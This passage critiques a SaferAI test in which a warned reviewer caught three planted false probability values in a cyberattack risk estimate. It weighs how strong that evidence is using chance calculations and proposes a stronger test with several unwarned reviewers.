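He objected to all three false values and correctly said whether each was too high or too low. This is useful because the errors partly cancel out and would have been hard to spot in the final result. The three original values multiply to 31.5% and the false ones to 19%, so missing the errors would have lowered the estimated risk by about 40%.

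Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks, but a single reviewer is weak evidence for that. He was looking for errors because they had warned him, and ordinary reviewers might be less alert. His estimate of 60% for the first step also lies between the original value and the false one, so the false value may have influenced him.

The result also depends on how many of the nine genuine values he objected to, but SaferAI describes only his comments on the false ones. A reviewer who objected to three of the twelve values at random would pick exactly the three false ones once in 220 attempts on average. One who objected to nine at random would include all three 38% of the time. A stronger test would use several reviewers, give them no warning and count false alarms. Even that test would show only whether reviewers notice numbers that differ from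 SaferAI's own estimates, which may be wrong.
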